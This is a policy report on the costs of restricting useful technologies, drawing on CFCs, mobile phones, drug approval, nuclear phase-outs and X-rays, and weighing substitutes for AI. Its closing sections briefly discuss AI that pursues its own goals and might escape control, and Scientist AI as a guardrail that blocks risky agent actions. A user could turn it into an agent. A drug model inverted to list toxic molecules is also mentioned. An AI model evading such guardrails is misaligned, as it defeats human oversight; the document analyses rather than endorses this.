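To judge whether the expense was justified, we need to estimate the harm that would have followed without it, which economists call the cost of inaction. Andersen and Clubb explain in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, a chapter of *Late lessons from early warnings*, that they first estimate the number of illnesses and deaths and then put a price on them.

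Regulators usually price a death using the "value of a statistical life", which American agencies derive from wages. If people want an extra $550 a year to take a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 such workers together accept $5.5 million for one expected death. American agencies used about that figure, in 1999 prices. The European Commission used €1.4 million, which it reduced to about €1 million for air pollution because most victims are old. So, with the same evidence, a European regulator can find that a restriction isn't worth its cost while an American one finds that it is.

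For CFCs, Andersen and Clubb start from an estimate that by 2050 the treaty will prevent about 47,000 cases of skin cancer a year in north-western Europe, about 500 of them fatal. They value the benefit at €3 billion a year or more, and at €10 billion to €11 billion for the whole European Union. At €1.4 million each, 500 deaths would account for only €0.7 billion of the €3 billion. The rest presumably covers other harm from ultraviolet light, which they scale up from the deaths using a ratio from American studies, so the total is quite sensitive to that ratio.

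These cancers may take 60 years to appear, and economists usually discount future harm, meaning that they count it for less than harm today. At 10 percent a year, a rate companies sometimes use, €1 million of harm in 60 years counts for about €3,300 now. At 1.4 percent, the rate in the British government's Stern review of climate change, it counts for about €434,000. A regulator who used the 10 percent rate would hardly ever restrict anything that causes cancer slowly.

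CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, though their effect on the climate played little part in the original case for the treaty. Andersen and Clubb credit the treaty with keeping the equivalent of 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air over two decades, worth €2,150 billion at €10 a tonne. The tonnage looks too high because it seems to assume that all emissions stopped in 1990. Emissions of 7.5 billion tonnes that year, growing at 3 percent a year, would add up to 215 billion by 2010. The true saving was smaller but still very large, and would probably outweigh even the Competitive Enterprise Institute's upper figure.

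The cost of a harm is harder to estimate when scientists have only begun to suspect it. Andersen and Clubb put the cost of nitrate in British drinking water at €2.6 billion a year, based mostly on one study that linked nitrate to bladder cancer in older women in Iowa. A Dutch study found no such link, perhaps because Dutch water contains less nitrate. A regulator who thought the link 50 percent likely should count half of the €2.6 billion.

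### Forecast and actual costs

Forecasts of what a restriction will cost are also uncertain, and people who favour regulation often argue that these forecasts are nearly always too high. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) tested this on 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of only three.

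For *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), the working paper behind the article, the researchers asked more than 50 specialists for rules that had both an official cost forecast and a detailed later study of the actual cost. They counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within its margin of error or within 25 percent of it.

Regulators sometimes overestimate the cost of a rule because industry finds a cheaper way to comply. American regulators expected a 1974 limit on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, to cost at least four times what it did, partly because the industry had a new process on the market within a year. But a forecast can also be too high because a rule achieves less than planned. Coke plants, which bake coal for steelmaking, spent far less than expected on a 1976 rule to protect their workers, largely because many of them didn't fully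 comply. American federal agencies overestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they underestimated it. They and other regulators consistently overestimated it only for rules that put a price on pollution or let firms trade permits.

Whether forecasts overestimated the cost of replacing CFCs depends on when they were made. *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) used market prices to measure the actual cost, since a firm that keeps buying CFCs at a high price must find replacing them even more expensive. Forecasts from May 1986 were much too high for the two main CFCs and slightly too low for the one used as a solvent. By August 1988, after two years of intense research, the forecasts were too low.

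Later reviewers have been cautious about the general pattern. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) point out that the early surveys covered few rules, often the same ones, and relied partly on unpublished work. They examined 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70 percent of the rules, firms complied in ways that differed substantially from what the agency had expected. Few of the studies could establish a rule's total cost. In a review of the literature, Frank Ackerman, an economist at Tufts University, discusses the White House budget office's claim that agencies underestimate costs more often than they overestimate them. Forecasts of benefits can also be wrong. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, found that regulators had overestimated the benefits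 of 10 of 22 rules or requirements by at least a quarter.

The comparisons also leave out most of what this report calls forgone benefits. Harrington and colleagues looked at direct costs, chiefly equipment and its upkeep. The official forecasts left out both what users lose by accepting a different product and the value of inventions that firms never made. These omissions matter little for a chimney filter, but they would matter a great deal for a restriction on a technology used across the economy. The sample also includes only rules that governments adopted, and governments may have dropped proposals that looked too expensive.

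### When forcing fails

The same collection of rules includes two failures. When the EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb, farmers switched to the substitutes the agency had predicted, but these worked far less well than it had assumed, and it later allowed aldicarb again in some places. In 1978, American regulators set a strict limit on lead in workplace air, expecting smelters to adopt new processes. The only American smelter to use one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another process was still not ready in 1995. Companies mostly gave their workers protective gear instead, and in 1994 lead levels were still above the limit.

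A regulator who can't be sure that a substitute will arrive needs a way to relax the rule. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) recommends letting firms choose how to comply and notes that many rules have "escape hatches" in case costs turn out much higher than expected. The essential-use exemptions for CFCs served this purpose. But too many exemptions would remove the reason to invent substitutes, because they lower *p*.

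Even the CFC substitutes had faults. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), among the first, still contained chlorine, and by 1990 Congress had scheduled the most widely used one for an eventual ban. DuPont warned that the mere possibility of such rules would discourage investment in substitutes. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another group of substitutes, do not deplete the ozone layer, but many are strong greenhouse gases.

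CFCs were also a favourable case for technology forcing. The few large companies that made them expected to profit from the replacements. The requirements were easy to define and test, since a refrigerant has to boil at the right temperature without being flammable or toxic. Chemists also knew that the best candidates would be molecules much like CFCs with some or all of the chlorine replaced by hydrogen. A limit on AI might similarly push developers towards safer designs, but they would find it much harder to specify everything a replacement has to do.

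## What happened when a useful technology without a good substitute was restricted?

Governments gave most users of CFCs several years to find substitutes, and refrigerators kept running in the meantime. In other cases, regulators have held back or withdrawn a technology when people had no substitute or only a worse one. Economists have estimated the loss in a few of these cases, chiefly mobile phones in the United States, new medicines and nuclear power. Their results depend on what they think would have happened without the restriction, and most of the criticism concerns that estimate.

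### Mobile phones

AT&T, then the US telephone monopoly, had mobile phone technology ready in the early 1970s, but Americans could not buy the service until a network opened in Chicago in late 1983. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allots radio frequencies, had spent years deciding whether to give them to AT&T, its rivals or both. Customers in Japan and Scandinavia were already using equipment that AT&T's laboratories had invented. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman 1997) put the delay at seven to ten years and estimated what it cost American consumers.

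The estimate measures consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Before a product goes on sale, customers are in the same position as if its price were so high that nobody bought any. Hausman calls the price at which demand just reaches zero the "virtual price". Once the product is on sale, the keenest customer gains the whole difference between the virtual price and the real one, and the least keen gains almost nothing. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the average customer gains half the difference:

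*consumer surplus* = ½ × (*p*₀ − *p*) × *q*

*p*₀ is the virtual price, *p* the actual price and *q* the quantity sold. For example, the FCC and a federal court delayed voice mail for five to seven years. In the mid-1990s about 16 million customers paid around $8 a month for it, and Hausman put the virtual price at about $13. The average customer therefore gained $2.50 a month, and all customers together gained about $480 million a year. If the demand curve flattens out at high prices, so that a few people would pay a great deal, the yearly total rises to $1.27 billion.

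To find the virtual price, Hausman needed to know how strongly customers react to price. For mobile phones, he compared subscriptions in the 30 largest American metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993, when a typical monthly bill ranged from $55 in Buffalo to $125 in New York, and adjusted for differences in income, population and commuting time. A 10 percent higher price reduced mobile subscriptions by about 5 percent and demand for voice mail by about 16 percent.

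This difference matters because, with straight-line demand, the surplus equals spending divided by twice the sensitivity to price. For every dollar they spent, customers gained about 31 cents from voice mail (1 ÷ 3.22) and about 98 cents from mobile service (1 ÷ 1.02). Substitutes explain much of the gap. A household without voice mail could buy an answering machine, but a salesman without a mobile phone had to make do with a pager and a payphone. The method accounts for these substitutes, since someone who could manage nearly as well with a pager would pay little extra for a phone. It therefore measures the forgone benefit, *V* − *S*, after subtracting what customers paid for the service.

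Americans were spending about $24 billion a year on mobile service, so the straight-line method gives an annual surplus of about the same amount, and the curved method gives $50 billion. To estimate the loss from the years of delay, Hausman assumed that early phones would have cost more than they did in 1994 and, in his most cautious version, that half as many people would have wanted one. Even then, he estimated a loss of $16.7 billion in 1983 alone, and he put the loss from the whole delay at close to $100 billion.

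The economist Ariel Pakes, in a comment printed with Hausman's paper, objected that the calculation depends heavily on assumptions about demand at prices nobody had ever faced. But he found the lower figures believable, because some business customers would surely have paid more than $100 a month. In a second comment, Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, made the more damaging objection that a phone service in the 1970s would have been far more expensive than Hausman assumed, since a handset still cost $2,600 in 1983, compared with $250 in 1991.

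How much the delay mattered depends on why phones became cheap. If it was because computer chips became cheap, which would have happened anyway, the delay mainly hurt the few people who would have paid thousands of dollars for a phone in the 1970s. If it was because companies learned to make phones better by selling them, the delay also postponed the years when phones were cheap. Hausman's estimate is closer to the second explanation, and the truth is probably somewhere in between.

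Rosston also noted that the FCC's plans of 1974 and 1975 would have given each area a single operator, while its final decision created two competitors. So the wait had some option value, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. But because the FCC was not protecting anyone from a hazard, we can learn from the case about the losses a delay can cause, but almost nothing about what a precautionary delay might prevent.

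Hausman, an economist, also chose mobile phones as a case because they succeeded. He mentions AT&T's Picturephone, a video telephone that failed, and a ten-year delay to it would have done its few customers little harm. Regulators can't tell in advance which products will succeed, and companies are not much better at it. Around the time of its break-up in the early 1980s, AT&T expected about 1 million American mobile subscribers by 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996.

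### New medicines

Congress made drug approval much stricter in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), withheld approval under the existing safety rules. The new law mainly added a requirement that companies prove a drug worked. That requirement could have stopped products like DES, which did nothing to prevent miscarriage.

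In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first full attempt to weigh the law's costs against its benefits. He projected from earlier trends in the drug market that 41 new drugs a year would have appeared without the law (Mulligan 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*). The actual number was 16. The number of new drugs in America also fell by 54 percent relative to Britain, where companies had access to the same science.

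Peltzman checked whether the 25 missing drugs would have been useless, in which case the law had done its job. Drugs that the American Medical Association judged ineffective were more common before the law, but their share of sales was slightly higher after it. He also reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing a useless drug as they gained experience with it. If the law had kept such drugs off the market, sales of new drugs should have held up better over time than they did before the law, but they did not. He concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their prescriptions.

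The 41 is the weakest number here because it estimates what would have happened without the law, which nobody can observe. Thalidomide frightened companies and doctors as well as Congress, so fewer drugs might have appeared anyway. If the true figure without the law was 30, the law prevented 14 drugs a year, not 25. The British comparison makes an error that large less likely, though Britain also tightened its oversight after thalidomide. Peltzman's test of sales over time is also open to doubt, because steady sales don't show that a drug works. Doctors kept prescribing DES for years after the evidence had turned against it.

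Later studies have mostly looked at narrower, easier questions. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees in exchange for reviewing drugs faster. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, estimated that the faster reviews were worth $18 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies together, and that any loss of safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The smallest estimated gain exceeds the largest estimated loss by only $1.4 billion. This supports faster reviews but leaves open whether companies should have to prove that drugs work.

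Generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, allow a cleaner test. Doctors already know these medicines work, so slow approval does little to protect patients from useless ones. In 2015 the typical application took 42 months. According to Mulligan, the FDA found that a single generic sold for only 6 percent less than the brand-name drug, while with two on the market the discount was 48 percent. If the brand costs 100, delaying the second generic means patients pay 94 for something they could have had for 52. After the FDA made competition a priority in 2017, it approved 1,754 generics in two years, up from 1,286 in the previous two. Mulligan, who had been chief economist of the Trump administration's Council of Economic Advisers, calculates that easier approval somewhat reduces the reward for inventing drugs, but that the gain to consumers is larger.

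His paper also covers what people do while they wait. Before the FDA authorised COVID-19 vaccines, many people tried remedies that no regulator had tested. If a remedy was useless or harmful, *S* was negative, so waiting did them more harm than the formula would suggest with *S* set at zero.

### Nuclear power

Germany's phase-out of nuclear power is the best-measured case of a harmful substitute. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the German government closed eight of its seventeen reactors almost at once. It closed two more by 2017 and the last three in 2023. Nuclear power had supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity in 2010.

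Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning program on hourly records to predict each power station's output from conditions such as demand, fuel prices and weather, then ran it with and without the closures. A simple comparison of the years before and after would mislead, because Germany was also rapidly building wind and solar power and the price of coal was falling.

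Their results for an average year were:

- Nuclear output was 53.2 terawatt-hours lower than it would otherwise have been.
- Power stations burning hard coal produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more, and gas-fired ones 8.3 more.
- Net imports rose by 10.2 terawatt-hours.

Consumers still had electricity, which cost only about $1.6 billion a year more to produce or import. That figure understates how much worse the substitute was, because the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. At $7.9 million per statistical life, these deaths account for $8.7 billion of a total cost of about $12 billion a year. Climate damage accounts for another $1.8 billion.

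The total depends on the method. It falls to $6.4 billion if each life is valued at $3 million, and to about $10 billion if the closures are assumed to have also sped up investment in renewables. A separate calculation from air-pollution monitors near the power stations put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion, but it covered fewer pollutants and only people living within 20 kilometres. The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gave a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

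The phase-out also had the benefit of fewer accidents and less waste, which standard estimates value at about $3 per megawatt-hour, or $0.2 billion a year. A rough check using history gives a higher figure. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, with two very large accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one every 700 years. Estimates of the cost of Fukushima go up to $750 billion, so closing ten reactors would save an expected $1 billion or so a year. Much of the fallout from Fukushima blew out to sea, and an accident in the middle of Germany might cost several times as much. If it cost three times as much, the expected benefit would be about $3 billion a year, close to the lower end of the published range of costs for the phase-out. The phase-out probably did cost more than it saved, but an accident rate based on two accidents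 is uncertain, and the margin may be narrower than a comparison of $12 billion with $0.2 billion suggests.

After the Fukushima accident, all of Japan's reactors eventually stopped, utilities bought more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The higher prices caused an estimated 1,280 or so extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. That is more than the roughly 1,230 deaths that officials attributed to the evacuation around Fukushima.

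The government was also urging people to save electricity, which makes the effect of prices hard to isolate. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found that these campaigns raised deaths on very hot days, when people went without air conditioning. Comparing the deaths from cold with the evacuation is also of limited use, because closing the other reactors could not undo an accident that had already happened. Those deaths should be weighed against the accidents that the closures might have prevented. The evacuation was itself a precaution, and it probably killed more people than radiation has.

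### Why X-rays stayed in use

Doctors began using X-rays within weeks of Wilhelm Röntgen announcing their discovery around the start of 1896, because nothing else could show a fracture or a bullet without surgery. Reports of burns followed within months. Clarence Dally, who tested X-ray equipment for Thomas Edison, lost both arms to cancer and died in 1904. A monument that German radiologists put up in Hamburg in 1936 listed 169 people who had died from working with radiation.

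Regulators and medical societies never banned medical X-rays. In 1928 an international congress of radiologists set up a committee on protection, and in 1934 the committee recommended that workers receive no more than 0.2 roentgen a day. In modern units, that is roughly 500 millisieverts over a year of 250 working days. The committee's successor now recommends no more than 20 millisieverts a year on average, which is about 25 times stricter. Hospitals could meet the tighter limits with lead screens, more sensitive film and badges that record each worker's exposure, so they gave up little of what X-rays could do.

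The limits cover staff and the public but not patients, who both bear the risk and receive the benefit. The doctor has to judge that the examination will do the patient more good than harm, and then use the lowest dose that gives a usable picture.

As with asbestos and PCBs, regulators were stricter about the uses of X-rays that were easier to replace. From the 1920s many shoe shops had X-ray machines that showed customers their toes inside a new pair of shoes. American states began to ban these in the 1950s, since a shop assistant could check the fit by hand. In the same decade the British doctor Alice Stewart linked X-rays during pregnancy to cancer in the children, and ultrasound later replaced most of those X-rays.

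Dose limits work because radiation is easy to measure and lower doses do less harm. But the first limits came more than 30 years after the first injuries and were too loose. Committees tightened them repeatedly as they learned more, without having to stop hospitals that depended on X-rays from using them.

### Fossil fuels and solar power

Fossil fuels are much harder to limit in this way, because almost everything people do with them releases carbon dioxide. In 1965 scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson that these emissions could change the climate. Coal, oil and gas then supplied most of the world's energy, and solar cells were too expensive for most uses other than satellites. A ban would have stopped transport, heating and much of farming.

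Governments did not sign a climate treaty until 1992, and it set no binding limits on emissions. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 22 billion tonnes in the early 1990s to about 37 billion three decades later. Governments put up with the harm from a product when people want it badly and nothing can replace it.

Government support for a substitute changed the situation. Japan began to subsidise rooftop solar panels in 1994. In 2000 Germany required grid operators to buy solar electricity for 20 years at a fixed price, initially about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households paid for ordinary power. Electricity customers covered the difference through their bills. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built factories to meet the new demand.

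The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number ever made has doubled, so after ten doublings a panel costs about 11 percent of its original price. Early buyers were therefore also paying to make later panels cheaper. The cost of panels fell 97 percent between 1980 and 2012, and Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, attributed about 60 percent of that fall to policies that enlarged the market.

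Companies researched substitutes for CFCs because they expected a ban, which raised *p* in the rule *p* × *M* > *R*. No company in 2000 would have believed in a ban on coal. Guaranteed prices raised *M* instead, by making solar panels profitable to sell whether or not governments restricted fossil fuels. This was slow and expensive, and solar power still does little for aviation or steelmaking, but restrictions on coal are now far cheaper than they would have been in 1992. Germany paid to develop a clean substitute for coal while burning more coal in place of nuclear power.

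### Why the losers are hard to see

Supporters of faster drug approval call the people who died waiting for a good drug the "invisible graveyard". *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post on Mulligan's paper, argues that regulators lean towards delay because nobody sees these deaths.

Suppose a heart drug would save 1,000 people a year and approval takes two years longer than it should. Two thousand people die as a result, but their death certificates list heart disease, and their families and doctors don't know which of them the drug would have saved. If the FDA instead approves a drug that kills 200 people in some unusual way, investigators can often identify the victims and the official who signed the approval, so regulators who want to keep their jobs will worry more about those 200 deaths than about the 2,000.

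With products such as mobile phones, there is also no evidence of the loss until the restriction ends. Hausman could estimate the cost of the delay only because the phones eventually went on sale, which produced data on what people paid. If the FCC had never licensed them, those data would not exist. Pakes suggested estimating demand in advance from a product's characteristics, but that is difficult when nothing similar exists.

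Many victims of harmful products are just as hard to identify, though. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) gives this as one reason why 81 percent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. People remember Chernobyl, but nobody can trace a particular death from lung disease to a coal-fired power station. The victims of asbestos were hard to identify for decades too. People notice harm that is sudden and has an obvious cause, whether from a product or a restriction. A power cut would have turned Germans against the phase-out much faster than 1,100 scattered deaths a year. So the invisible graveyard is a good reason to estimate forgone benefits carefully, but it doesn't establish that regulators are usually too cautious.

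### How far AI resembles these cases

Holding back an AI model that nobody has used would be most like the delay to mobile phones. Its future users don't know what they are missing, and the developer's forecasts may be wrong by a factor of 40, as AT&T's were, or the model may fail as the Picturephone did. Withdrawing models that people already use would be closer to the German closures. Users would immediately switch to whatever was available, and some of the replacements might do more harm than the models did.

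Medicines are a weaker comparison for AI than nuclear power is. The FDA can test a drug for one disease in one group of patients, and even so, economists disagree about Peltzman's result. A general-purpose AI model has open-ended uses, so a regulator could not require the same kind of proof that it works. With both nuclear power and AI, the main fear is of a rare disaster, but nuclear engineers can estimate how rare from thousands of reactor-years of experience. There is no comparable record for the disasters that people fear from advanced AI.

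X-rays are the most attractive precedent, since doctors kept nearly all of the benefit. But training compute only loosely tracks how dangerous an AI model is, whereas a radiation badge measures the radiation that does the damage.

Fossil fuels come closest to AI in the breadth of their uses. Governments have replaced them one use at a time, as they did with asbestos. They have made the most progress in electricity generation and almost none in long-distance flight.

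## Is there anything that could replace AI?

Governments have been replacing fossil fuels one use at a time, and it would make little sense to look for a single substitute for AI either. People who call AI irreplaceable may mean that no other tool can do a certain task, that no other model matches the one they use, or that nothing could replace the technology as a whole. The first two claims are mostly false, but the third is closer to true, and the argument for it comes from economists' work on general-purpose technologies.

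### General-purpose technologies

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1992, published in a journal in 1995) is the standard account of why a few inventions, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer chip, seem to have driven whole eras of economic growth. They argue that these inventions are widely used and steadily improved, and that each improvement makes research more productive in the industries that use them, which leads to further inventions.

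Much of the productivity gain from electric motors, for example, came from redesigning factories, although cheaper power also saved some money. A steam-powered factory had a large engine that drove its machines through shafts and belts, so managers had to group the machines around it according to how much power they needed. Small electric motors let them put each machine wherever the work required it. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80 percent by 1930.

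These follow-on inventions raise the cost of a restriction. Suppose a restriction takes away two uses of a technology, each worth 10 a year more than its substitute. Losing them costs 20 a year. If engineers would also have combined the two uses into a new product worth another 30 a year, the total cost is 50 a year, and nobody listing the uses beforehand could have known to include that product.

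The same history shows that general-purpose technologies can have substitutes. The electric motor replaced the steam engine because both turned a shaft continuously. But the change took about thirty years, and the electric motor was itself a general-purpose technology.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, use a stricter definition with six conditions, one of which is that the technology has no close substitutes. Their example is electricity, without which most modern devices could not work. They need this condition to answer the economic historian Alexander Field, who objected that a felt-tipped pen is also a general-purpose invention. Felt-tipped pens do not meet the condition because, although people use them everywhere, they could easily use another kind of pen.

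On this definition, a technology must have no substitute to count as general-purpose, so it is circular to argue that AI has no substitute because it is a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues also point out that technologies become general-purpose over time. The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 but clearly did by 1990. AI is probably somewhere in between. People were writing letters, translating contracts and fixing software long before language models, but more and more products are built around AI and would stop working without it.

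### Tasks, models and the whole technology

Most individual tasks that people give to AI can also be done by an older method. Someone who wants a fact can use a search engine, and someone who wants a contract explained can ask a lawyer. Whether the older method counts as a substitute depends on its price. Suppose a lawyer charges 200 to explain a contract and an AI model does it equally well for 1. Without AI, a company that values the explanation at 300 would hire the lawyer and be 199 worse off. A tenant who values it at 30 would be only 29 worse off but would go without an explanation.

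The older method can also be more dangerous. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites resistance to self-driving cars, which it describes as safer than human drivers. If a restriction on these cars keeps people driving, the extra crashes are one of the restriction's harms.

One AI model can usually replace another. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and developers can adapt a general-purpose model to a new job by giving it different instructions or by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples of the job. Most users would therefore lose very little if one company withdrew its model. The withdrawal might also do little to protect them if they moved to a rival's model with the same hazard, as solvent users might have moved from trichloroethylene to perchloroethylene. A rule covering every model of a certain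 ability would prevent that, but it would also remove the nearest substitutes, leaving older or weaker models.

The substitute for AI as a whole is everything people used before it. Economic historians have tried to estimate the loss from doing without an earlier technology, the American railroads. In 1964 Robert Fogel argued that rivers and canals could have carried much of the freight at only moderately higher cost, and estimated that the country would have lost 2.7 percent of its output in 1890 without railroads.

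In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) found that Fogel's estimate misses what railroads did for factories. In the census records, manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of goods they sold. Borrowing limits and weak competition, among other things, kept many factories smaller than they should have been, so when one expanded by a dollar's worth of goods, the country gained about 20 cents. Factories expanded because railroads brought them more customers and cheaper supplies. Without railroads, the country would have lost a further 5.5 percent, bringing the total to 8.2 percent, three times Fogel's figure. Building more canals would have recovered only a small part of that loss.

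They also estimate a loss of 27 percent if fewer people had settled in the United States, but that figure is less relevant here because it includes the output of immigrants who would have worked somewhere else.

Adding up AI's advantage over the old method on each task could therefore underestimate its value, as Fogel's method did, if AI led to growth in useful businesses that are now too small. But the factor of three comes from a model of the 1890 economy, and there is no reason to expect the same number for AI.

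### Narrow scientific systems

Some substitutes for asbestos turned out to be hazardous because their fibres were also long, thin and durable. A safer substitute for frontier models would likewise have to lack whatever makes those models dangerous, and experts disagree about what that is. Some worry mainly about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, and others about systems that pursue goals of their own.

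Narrow systems, which do one kind of task, have the best record as substitutes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out a single shape in a laboratory could take months or years. The version that made AlphaFold famous had about 93 million parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has about 7,000 times as many.

AlphaFold's developers could train it because scientists had spent half a century collecting protein structures in a public database. Few other tasks have so many known correct answers to train on. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) write in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that developers usually have to rebuild a narrow system from scratch for each new task. If building one costs 2 million, a company will do it for a use worth 20 million, but not for any of 10,000 different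 uses worth 50,000 each, even though together they are worth 500 million. Asbestos was easier to replace in this respect because many of its uses were large enough to support a separate product.

Narrow systems also don't do everything that scientists want from AI. A biologist with a predicted protein shape still has to read the literature, write analysis code and plan the next experiment, and a general-purpose model can help with all three. If regulators withdrew general-purpose models but kept AlphaFold available, biologists would still have the predictions but might take longer to make use of them.

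The great advantage of single-purpose AI systems for a regulator is that they are easier to test. Wang and colleagues explain that evaluators can set aside cases with known answers and count how often a system gets them right. This works because the system, unlike a general-purpose model, has one purpose and a limited range of inputs.

But a narrow system can still be dangerous. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had reversed one setting in a model they used to look for medicines, so that it rewarded toxic molecules instead of penalising them. In less than six hours it listed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them, and making them would have been much harder than listing them. A narrow system is very unlikely to escape human control,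 but someone could misuse it. Replacing general models with narrow ones could therefore be a regrettable substitution for anyone whose main fear is chemical or biological weapons.

### Tool AI

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a wider class of substitutes in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high capability in one system. He would prohibit systems that have all three to a high degree and keep the rest, which he calls Tool AI. These include bots that bid in auctions, which are autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, which is narrow but capable enough to beat the best human players of the board game Go. Systems with two of the properties would need careful management.

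Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little" under such a rule. He argues that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and that better tools would help existing scientists make discoveries. Society could also build the prohibited systems later, once someone had found a way to make them safe, and most people would still get the benefits. He admits that cures for diseases would come later and calls this "a real cost".

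He doesn't estimate how much would be lost, which depends on how much of AI's value comes from autonomy. When he wrote the chapter, he could say that people still made the important decisions in most AI systems. Companies now sell general-purpose agents, which plan and act by themselves to reach a goal and can complete long software projects with little supervision. A strict version of his rule might take away products people already use, while a looser version would affect only future systems but leave more of the risk in place.

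Aguirre also wants guarantees for autonomous systems, each giving the chance of failure and a reason to believe that number. One possible source is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as an off switch that always works. He wrote that this was possible for quite short programs. It has since become easier. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. But proving that an ordinary program won't crash is still much easier than proving how a large AI model will behave.

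Tool AI would not remove every hazard. Aguirre mentions help with chemical weapons, scams that impersonate real people, lost jobs and personalised manipulation. When asked whether society can manage these, he answers "a clear...maybe". He also proposes combining several limited components into a more powerful system. Someone could use the same approach to join harmless parts into a system with all three of the properties he wants to keep apart, so a regulator would have to examine the assembled system as well as its parts.

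### AI that does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a design for an AI that is intelligent but unable to pursue goals. One part, the world model, produces theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. The other part, the inference machine, uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

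Suppose someone asks whether a new drug will lower blood pressure. The world model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a theory under which the drug has a 90 percent chance of working, and 0.4 to a rival theory under which the chance is 20 percent. The inference machine outputs 62 percent, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A system that used only the more likely theory would output 90 percent.

Today's language models learn largely by predicting what people would write, which may be false or dishonest. Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would treat a written claim as evidence that someone made it and separately estimate whether it was true. It would keep no memory between questions and have no goals of its own, so it would have no incentive to give misleading answers. They argue that it could still propose theories and design experiments, so science would keep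 many of the benefits of advanced AI.

With Scientist AI, people would give up having the AI do the work. A company that wanted a program written, tested and installed overnight would need its own staff or an ordinary agent. If it used an agent, the researchers suggest adding Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from each action the agent proposes and blocks the action if the chance is too high. Scientist AI would then make agents safer, as lead screens did for X-rays, but would not replace them as ultrasound machines replaced some X-rays.

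The researchers acknowledge that a user could ask the system for help with a biological weapon or propaganda. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having another program carry out the answers. They would have a second copy of the system screen the questions and answers, but they say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. The system would therefore have to improve along with frontier models, so it could not be used to avoid building very capable AI.

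Scientist AI is still a research plan, while AlphaFold and many kinds of Tool AI already exist. The Scientist AI researchers intend to adapt an existing frontier model first, which they expect to offer weaker safety guarantees than a system trained with the new method from the start. The prospect of a ban on agents might speed up the research, as the prospect of a ban on CFCs did for CFC substitutes. But nobody can yet say how useful the finished system would be as a substitute for an agent.

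### AI as an ordinary technology

The search for safer substitutes assumes that AI is unusually dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should treat AI like electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because companies have to turn new models into products, which people and organisations then have to learn to use. They also think people can stay in control of AI without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

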